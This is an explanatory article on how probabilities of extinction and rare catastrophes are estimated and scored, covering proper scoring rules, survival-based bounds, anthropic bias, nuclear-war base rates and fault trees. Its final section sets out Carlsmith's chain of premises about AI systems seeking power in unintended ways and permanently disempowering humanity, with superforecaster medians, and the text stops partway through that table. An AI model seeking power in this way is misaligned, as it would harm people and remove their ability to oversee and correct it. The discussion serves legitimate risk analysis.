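# Forecasting extinction and other rare catastrophes: how estimates are made, tested and argued for

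## Why forecasts of extinction cannot be checked in time

Forecasting catastrophes means putting probabilities on events that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid strike or an accident with a powerful technology. People want these probabilities because prevention costs money and nobody can guard against everything. A weather forecaster earns trust over thousands of days because anyone can compare each forecast with the weather. Forecasters of catastrophe have no such record, and most will not have one before someone has to act on their forecasts.

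A common threshold for a catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of the world's population, usually within five years. Extinction is the end of humanity, although the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000. Some writers use the broader term "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

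Current estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave a median of 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

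Some of these people are answering different questions. Hubinger was writing about the death of everyone by about 2036. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Hubinger's outcome is narrower and has an earlier deadline, so anyone who gives it more than a 10% chance should give the panel's outcome at least as high a chance, unless the deaths took much longer than five years. Hubinger and the median expert therefore differ by at least a factor of five, and probably more. Other pairs of figures are harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a chance of human extinction, while Axios reports his range of 10% to 25% as the chance of a "catastrophic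 outcome", which might not mean extinction.

### How to score a probability

Each of these numbers is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. For common events, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in a comparable record, and can later compare the credences with what happened. One test is calibration. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster can quote the base rate every time without distinguishing dangerous years from safe ones.

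Scoring rules grade calibration together with sharpness, meaning how far the forecasts commit themselves. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write the two standard rules as

Brier score = 2(1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln f, from 0 (best) to −∞ (worst)

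If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen, f, the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is 0.99, the Brier score is 0.0002 and the logarithmic score is −0.010. If the event does happen, f is 0.01 and the scores are 1.96 and −4.6.

The logarithmic and Brier rules are both proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs. If the true probability is p\* and the forecaster reports p, the expected logarithmic score is p\* ln p + (1 − p\*) ln(1 − p). Its slope is p\*/p − (1 − p\*)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = p\*. Under the Brier rule, reporting p instead of p\* worsens the expected score by 2(p − p\*)², which is also zero only at p = p\*.

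A scoring rule can easily be improper, meaning that a forecast other than the true probability can get the best expected score. Seismologists had been ranking earthquake models with a "parimutuel gambling" score, in which the models compete for a shared pot. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more models compete. If an earthquake is unlikely and most of the rival forecasts are too high, a forecast below the true rate can have higher expected winnings than an accurate one.

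For tiny probabilities, the choice between the two proper rules matters a good deal. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between forecast and truth. If the true rate is 1%, saying 0.1% worsens a forecaster's score by 0.000162 on average, the same as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%, even though the first error understates a danger tenfold. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, and its average penalty for the first error is about 87 times that for the second. In a tournament that mixes everyday questions with remote dangers, how well someone forecasts the dangers barely affects their average Brier score.

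Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event whose true rate is 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, because zero is closer to the true rate in absolute terms. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast of zero scores minus infinity the first time the event occurs. Serafini and colleagues used the same rate in their own comparison because it resembles the probability that seismologists estimated, in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake, for a shock above magnitude 5.5 near where it struck.

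For these reasons, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks. Its drawback is that a few surprising events can dominate a forecaster's record, and assigning zero probability to an event that then happens ruins it permanently. That severity seems about right for a question about human survival. But a forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, and there are three separate obstacles to that.

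### The outcome is too distant

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasting testable by insisting on precise questions. The next step, as Harford (2026) puts it in *The problem with P(doom)*, is to "set a deadline and wait". The wait is the main difficulty with questions about 2050 or 2100. Karger and colleagues point out that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Forecasters also improve through feedback, and one answer every 25 years is too little for them to improve much.

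Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper if one multiplies every payment by the same constant. Even if delay removes most of a reward's value, forecasters therefore still earn the most in expectation by reporting what they believe. But the reward may be too small to make careful research worthwhile.

Suppose no AI catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050. A forecaster who put the chance of one by then at 2% gave that outcome a probability of 0.98, and one who said 10% gave it 0.90. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other, is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. Even after a quarter of a century, the outcome would give people very little reason to switch from one forecast to the other.

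### The event is too rare to give a sample

The natural remedy is to ask many questions and add up the scores. How many it takes follows from the formulas. Imagine a long series of independent questions, on each of which one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, and let the true rate be 1%. Each time the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 over the other. Each time it fails to happen, that forecaster loses ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905. The average gain is

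0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 per question,

in nats, the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms. These gains add up from question to question, and their sum is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20 = 2.996, and 2.996 divided by 0.01407 comes to about 213 questions.

If the true rate is 0.1% instead, the forecaster who said 0.1% gains on average 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674 nats per question over the other. It then takes about 445 questions to get equally strong evidence.

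Both figures are averages, and the averages flatter the method. When the true rate is 1%, a run of 213 questions can turn out like this:

| Events in 213 questions | Chance of that many | Forecaster the record favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by about 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 1%, by about 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by about 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | 1%, by about 150 to 1 or more |

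The better forecaster reaches 20 to 1 only about a third of the time, and about one run in eight favors the worse forecaster. With one question a year about a single hazard, 213 questions would take 213 years. Pooling different hazards would shorten the wait, but the questions would have to be independent, and they might not be, since a great war could raise the risks of pandemic and famine together.

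Nearly all the information in the table comes from the events. One event multiplies the odds between the forecasters by ten, while a question that resolves without one shifts them by less than 1%. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, proved a general result of this kind. They asked how many times an observer must toss two dice, each with an unknown and possibly tiny chance of landing on a certain side, to judge the relative chances correctly. Under mild conditions on the observer's starting beliefs, the expected number of times the dice land on that side must pass a fixed threshold, however rare that outcome is. An event ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many trials. In the worked example, telling 0.1% from 0.01% when 0.1% is true takes about 2,135 questions, compared with 213 for telling 1% from 0.1%.

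*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations of statistical tests for whether two variables are related. With the number of events fixed, two standard correlation tests detected a real relationship only 50% to 60% of the time, and enlarging the rest of the sample did not help. With 500 events, every test detected the relationship every time, but no one studying catastrophes has that many events to work with.

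Detecting small differences in forecasting skill takes many predictions, even when the events are not rare. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calculates how many predictions are needed to show that an agent differs from the market consensus. For the small differences its simulations produced, an 80% chance of detection requires between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

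A test of forecasts has to include the years without disasters as well as the years with them. If it includes only the disasters that happened, whoever predicted disaster every time will have the best record, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the most skilful forecasts available will look bad when the events are hard to predict.

### If it happens, nobody is left to keep score

Extinction would also leave nobody to reward an accurate forecast, a problem that more time or data cannot solve. Lehmann illustrates this with a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and who will pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. The adviser can collect only if the firm survives, so the adviser does best to report a zero chance of bankruptcy, regardless of the firm's finances.

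A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p, and reports r, would normally expect a logarithmic score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The term p ln r penalizes low reports, but it applies only if extinction happens, when no one is left to be scored. Without that term, the expected score is (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0 for every p below 1, so the forecaster has an incentive to report zero. The Brier score creates the same incentive.

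Paying forecasters only if people survive distorts their incentives much more than ordinary uncertainty about payment does. If an organiser checks one forecast in ten at random, the expected payments for both outcomes shrink by the same factor, so an honest forecast still earns the most on average. But forecasts of extinction can be checked only if people survive, which excludes exactly the cases in which a low forecast was wrong.

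A catastrophe at the 10% threshold would leave most people alive, so it would weaken the incentive to forecast accurately without removing it. Suppose a forecaster believes the catastrophe has probability p, expects to collect the reward with probability s if it happens, and is certain to collect it otherwise. The report that maximizes the expected reward is then sp/(sp + 1 − p). A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and has an even chance of being paid after a catastrophe would do best to report about 5.3%. Real forecasters may not shade their numbers in this way, since many work for no reward and some care a great deal about the answer, but the formula does mean that a prize for accuracy cannot be what keeps them honest.

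The record has the same bias as the payment. Between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% a year, only the event itself could count strongly for the higher one, and if that event is extinction, no one will be left to record it. Each year that people survive shifts the score towards the lower forecast by a little under 1%, even if the higher one is correct.

Estimates that nobody can score still influence decisions, and this has led to an argument about whether forecasters should aim for accuracy. Karger and colleagues report that some scholars consider underestimating an existential risk much worse than overestimating it, and would score forecasts accordingly. Karger and colleagues disagree, arguing that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policymakers rather than change the forecast. Their position depends on separating what makes an estimate of catastrophe well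 founded from what makes people accept it. These questions are easy to confuse when no outcome is available to settle either.

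## Estimates from the historical record

The most direct evidence about the risk of human extinction is how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the yearly chance of natural extinction were high. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival to set an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes, including causes that nobody has discovered.

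Assume that the chance of extinction is the same small number m every year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − m) multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to exp(−mT). With T = 200,000, the rate that makes survival a one-in-ten event is

m = ln 10 / 200,000 = 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year,

and the rate that makes survival a one-in-a-million event is

m = ln 1,000,000 / 200,000 = 0.0000691, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

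Over a century, these rates come to about 0.12% and 0.69%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below the lower rate and almost certainly below the higher. Their calculation shows how badly a high rate fits the record, not how probable a high rate is, so someone who started with strong reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. Counting from the 315,000-year-old fossils found in Morocco lowers the one-in-ten figure to 1 in 137,000, and counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

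Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the bound with other evidence. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the 200,000-year bounds, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are much more frequent than extinctions at these rates. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, or about 12 times in 200,000 years. If every such eruption were fatal, humanity's chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 130,000, so presumably most of them are not. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

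The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and man-made climate change. It may also fail for natural hazards that modern conditions have made worse, such as a disease that spreads by air travel. It can still serve as a partial check on such hazards, because anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the tightest bound. The bound also applies only to extinction, since humanity would still have survived a catastrophe that killed a tenth of its population 100,000 years ago.

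### Whether survivors can trust their own record

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates from the historical record understate how often the deadliest events occur. People can only observe a past that humanity survived, so they would find no extinction in their history even if extinction were common. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that would have left no one to observe them.

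Their simplest model has a single possible disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be its probability over some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still contain people at the end of the period, the share that had an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 50% and Q = 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They expect the bias wherever scientists estimate a hazard mainly from traces on Earth. The bias matters less for asteroids, which astronomers can count with telescopes, and for exploding stars, which they can see in other galaxies.

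In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for evidence free of this bias. For most planet-destroying events, they point to other planets and stars, because people on Earth could have survived to see those destroyed. This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming.

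Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit the rate of vacuum decay. If decay were frequent, it would usually destroy a region of space before late planets could form there, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed before Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimated distribution of formation times for habitable planets by exp(−t/τ), the chance that a region lasts until time t if decay strikes on average once every τ years. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They therefore put the rate below about one per billion years.

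In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the argument fails for most hazards. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet forms. If such strikes come at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so Earth's formation date carries no information about the rate. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version.

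Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias could affect their bound by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the bias is small. Even in the worst case, the one-in-ten bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. When extinction is frequent, the species that survive to become observers must have done so quickly, so they look back on a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low rate. The bound fails only if the step takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

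The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that any correction is needed. The models above take the existence of observers as given and use only the rest of the record as evidence. But long survival is also evidence that deadly events are rare, and Thomas argues that leaving it out amounts to ignoring a base rate.

Some numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose people look back on 11 equal periods and find exactly one eruption, with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, or 9.1% per period. Compare that rate with the 50% rate in the example from Ćirković and colleagues:

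| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 50% | Chance if the rate is 9.1% | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The shadow argument rests on the second row, which does favor the higher rate, but the first row outweighs it. More generally, the chance of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ. The deadliness of eruptions affects only Qᵏ, which is the same for every value of P, so the best-fitting rate is still k/n. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same structure.

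The remaining dispute is whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth and would have existed whatever happened here. She could clearly count Earth's long survival as evidence, and Thomas sees no relevant difference between her evidence and the evidence of someone on Earth. He acknowledges that this depends on a contested view about how to reason when chance events affect the number of observers. His argument looks strong for the toy model, and if it is right, the original survival bound needs no correction. Even if it is wrong, the bound changes by less than a factor of two unless the time needed to produce observers is almost fixed.

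### Laplace's rule and nuclear war

Nuclear war has a much shorter record. Forecasters often start from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with little history: if something has happened S times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(S + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every possible value of p, the chance of the event in each trial, as equally likely at the start. After n trials without the event, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

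To apply the rule to nuclear weapons, someone has to decide when the trials began. With one trial a year up to the end of 2025, and the two bombings of 1945 as a single use, the results are:

| Start of the record | Years | Wartime uses | Chance of use in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945, the first use | 81 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb | 76 | 0 | 1.3% |
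| 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed | 34 | 0 | 2.8% |

All three starting years are defensible. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) starts with the simple frequency, one use in 74 years or 1.4% a year, then gives reasons to distrust it, mainly that only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, so nobody could retaliate. These figures also cover any wartime use of a nuclear weapon, which could kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

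*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* describes a more basic fault, which is that the rule gives 1/2 when there are no years of data. In 1950 it would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%, though people already had good reasons to think the chance was lower. The paper proposes using 1/(n + M + 2) instead, where n is the number of years without the event and M is chosen so that the first year's figure looks reasonable in light of similar events. For nuclear war, it suggests looking at how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries. With 76 years since 1950 and no nuclear war, the estimate falls from 1.3% to 0.8% if M is 50, and to 0.4% if M is 200.

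Near misses are another possible comparison class. Rethink Priorities cites a list of 18 close calls caused by accidents and errors, such as the moonrise that an American warning system reported as a missile attack in 1960. If each is treated as a trial that ended without war, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1-in-20 chance of ending in war. With 18 close calls in 74 years, the risk is about 1.2% a year. A list of 60 incidents would give 1.3%, because a longer list makes close calls look more frequent but each one less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. Near misses help only if analysts can judge how close each one came to war, and they disagree about that. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the false alarms ended when officers found no other sign of an attack, which could mean that the safeguards work. It also cites a study of inadvertent war between the United States and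 Russia with a median estimate of 0.9% a year and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

Estimates from Laplace's rule can depend on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if the decade is one trial, but 52% if each year is a trial. They recommend a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T years without the event, the chance of another t years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). If the event has happened S times in a T-year record that starts with the first occurrence, the chance is 1/(1 + t/T)ˢ.

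Sevilla and Erdil mention three pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, the earliest in the second century. Their formula puts the chance of another such pandemic in the next hundred years at about 15%. It puts the chance that nuclear weapons will be used within a century at 57%, based on 76 years without their use.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares two ways to extend a forecast of a little over 1% a year to a century. The chance of war over the century is 76% if the annual risk is fixed, but 57% if forecasters lower their estimate as years pass without war. The fixed-risk calculation treats the annual figure as known, like the bias of a coin, when it is a guess that later evidence should change.

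### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Analysts can also fit a curve to the sizes of past disasters that were too small to count as catastrophes, then extend it to sizes nobody has seen. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites studies that do this for solar flares, influenza pandemics and deaths from biological weapons.

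The choice of curve greatly affects the estimate. Under a power law, the chance that an event of at least size x₀ reaches size x is (x/x₀)^−α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large events. For a war that kills at least 0.1% of humanity, the chance that it kills at least 10%, a hundred times as many people, is 1 in 100 if α is 1 and 1 in 10 if α is 0.5. An exponential curve, which one study used for influenza, falls much faster. If the average excess over the threshold were another 0.1% of humanity, the exponential curve would put the same chance at exp(−99), which is effectively zero.

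The data determine α only loosely. The usual estimate has a standard error of about α/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With 50 wars and an estimate of 1, the 95% range for α runs from about 0.72 to 1.28. Across that range, the share of wars that kill at least 10% of humanity falls from 3.6% to 0.3%. This 13-fold range assumes that the power law is correct and that the historical death tolls are accurate.

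An unlimited power law with α at or below 1 also has an infinite average, although no war can kill more people than exist. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb addressed this problem in their work on wars over the past 2,000 years, and later studied pandemics. They rescale the death tolls so that the upper limit becomes infinite, fit a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard curve for values above a high threshold) to the largest events, and convert the result back to the original scale. For wars, the implied average death toll was considerably higher than the average in the record. The recorded average is lower because it leaves out the worst wars possible under the curve, which have not happened.

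The estimate is fragile because the tail depends largely on a few of the biggest events, and historians' figures for those events are often poor. It also depends on what analysts count. In the debate around *Can a war cause human extinction?*, one side models annual war deaths as a share of the world's population, while a critic prefers deaths per war, the usual practice in international relations. The critic adds that about a third of the standard dataset covers wars before 1900, when a war across several continents was not possible. Extending any of these curves to extinction requires a further leap, because few past wars offer any evidence about what extinction would take. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

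Some critics conclude that single-number forecasts are useless for heavy-tailed events. Defenders can reply that the objection is strongest for averages, because one future pandemic could dominate the average death toll. The chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is always between 0 and 1, and people can compare it with other risks and revise it. Beard and colleagues add that nobody can set priorities among dangers without some such numbers. This reply is fair, but the 13-fold range above was for a probability of this kind, so forecasters should report the range along with the single number.

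### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. The ratings are their informal judgments.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
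| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (diagrams that allow for linked causes) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
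| Surveys weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Historical extrapolation gets low marks for everything except accessibility. Analysts can get very different results from the same data depending on how they treat it, so the numbers are less objective than they look. Beard and colleagues quote a geophysicist who compared two estimates for an extreme solar storm and could conclude only that its probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". The methods rated most rigorous take far more skill and money, or require experts to supply numbers for each step of a possible disaster.

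Philosophical arguments give even worse estimates. The best known, the doomsday argument, treats a person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live and infers that humanity is unlikely to be near its beginning. One version gives a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance that it dies out within a century.

### Hazards without a record

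Some new technologies produce events that also occur in nature, so the historical record can help estimate their risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which is evidence that the collider would not cause such a catastrophe.

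The strength of this reassurance depends on the same formula as the survival bound. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent notes that if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's survival rules that out. But on the most conservative assumptions, a collider risk of 1 in 10,000 would imply only about one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's history, which would give the Moon a 37% chance of surviving, or exp(−1). Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size.

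Tegmark and Bostrom reached a much lower estimate for accelerators, one in a trillion a year, by assuming that nature triggers such disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. Kent replied that the factor is only ten under sufficiently conservative assumptions, and that nobody had shown that those assumptions were unlikely enough to justify such a low estimate.

Engineered viruses and advanced AI have no natural counterpart with a record going back billions of years. Their risks may also change quickly as the technology improves, so a constant annual rate is a poor model. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes a "state risk", which is present every year, from a "step risk", which arises when humanity passes through a transition such as the development of powerful AI. Years without a catastrophe before such a transition are little evidence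 about how it will go.

The repaired version of Laplace's rule can still give an estimate from the record, but the result depends almost entirely on the comparison class. Suppose a hazard appeared five years ago and has caused no catastrophe. With M = 10, the rule gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe in the next year, and with M = 1,000 it gives 0.1%. Five more years without a catastrophe would lower the first estimate only to 4.5% and barely change the second. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

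## Estimates built from a chain of steps, and errors in the argument behind them

When an event has no record of its own, analysts can break it into parts that do have records, or that are at least easier to judge. Engineers do this with fault trees. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back through everything that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and at an OR gate it is

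1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is close to their sum when all of them are small.

The steps in a chain are often not independent. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm only if two sensors fail together, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in a million. If one failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other sensor, such as a power cut, both fail about 1 time in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

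An event tree starts with a first event and traces its possible consequences, giving each a probability that depends on the ones before it. Probabilistic risk assessment uses models of this kind to estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and that nuclear engineers now use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core.

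The cryptographer Martin Hellman applied the same approach to nuclear deterrence. As Beard and colleagues describe it, he estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events in sequence. A chain of that form might look like this, with figures invented to show the arithmetic:

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
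| A dangerous dispute between nuclear powers begins in a given year | 5% | 5% |
| It grows into a crisis like the one over Cuba | 30% | 30% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 40% |
| That use grows into a full nuclear war | 10% | 40% |
| Product, per year | 0.015% | 0.24% |

There is some historical evidence for the first two steps but almost none for the last two, because no country has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could respond with its own. Guesses about those last two steps produce the whole 16-fold range. The chain also covers only one route to war, so the product understates the total risk. A full fault tree would use an OR gate to add other routes, such as an attack ordered in response to a false alarm. Beard and colleagues add that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist".

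Estimates that break a risk into the same steps can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and biosecurity then fails, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI, and explain why ordinary fault trees do not fit. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. The network's behaviour may also change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers never put in the diagram. Under their framework, assessors therefore start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace paths from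 these to harms in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind each judgment.

Broad ranges suit the quality of the evidence, but multiplying the steps together quickly widens the range of the final estimate. If the highest and lowest values for each of four steps differ by a factor of ten, the highest and lowest products differ by a factor of 10,000.

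### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline.

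1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.** Carlsmith based this on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers to substitute theirs.
2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** Many valuable tasks seem to need planning, although collections of narrower systems might do the work instead.
3. **It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.** Carlsmith expected that developers would struggle to control a system's objectives, but also that testing would reveal many of the problems.
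4. **Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.** Less careful developers might press ahead, unless smaller accidents had already prompted a response.
5. **This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 40%.** A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from a loss of control over the world.
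6. **The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.** Carlsmith said he had not thought about this one very much.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. This figure cannot be compared directly with forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because people could lose power without dying.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios the premises miss. As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises, which gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%, but he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

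In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone would not explain the change, because the product would be only 7.9% if the first premise were certain and the others stayed the same. Even with the first two certain, it would be 9.9%, so he must also have become more worried about the later premises or about routes outside the chain.

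The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-range questions, to rate the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their medians from May 2023, after they had discussed the questions as a team. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
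| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% |
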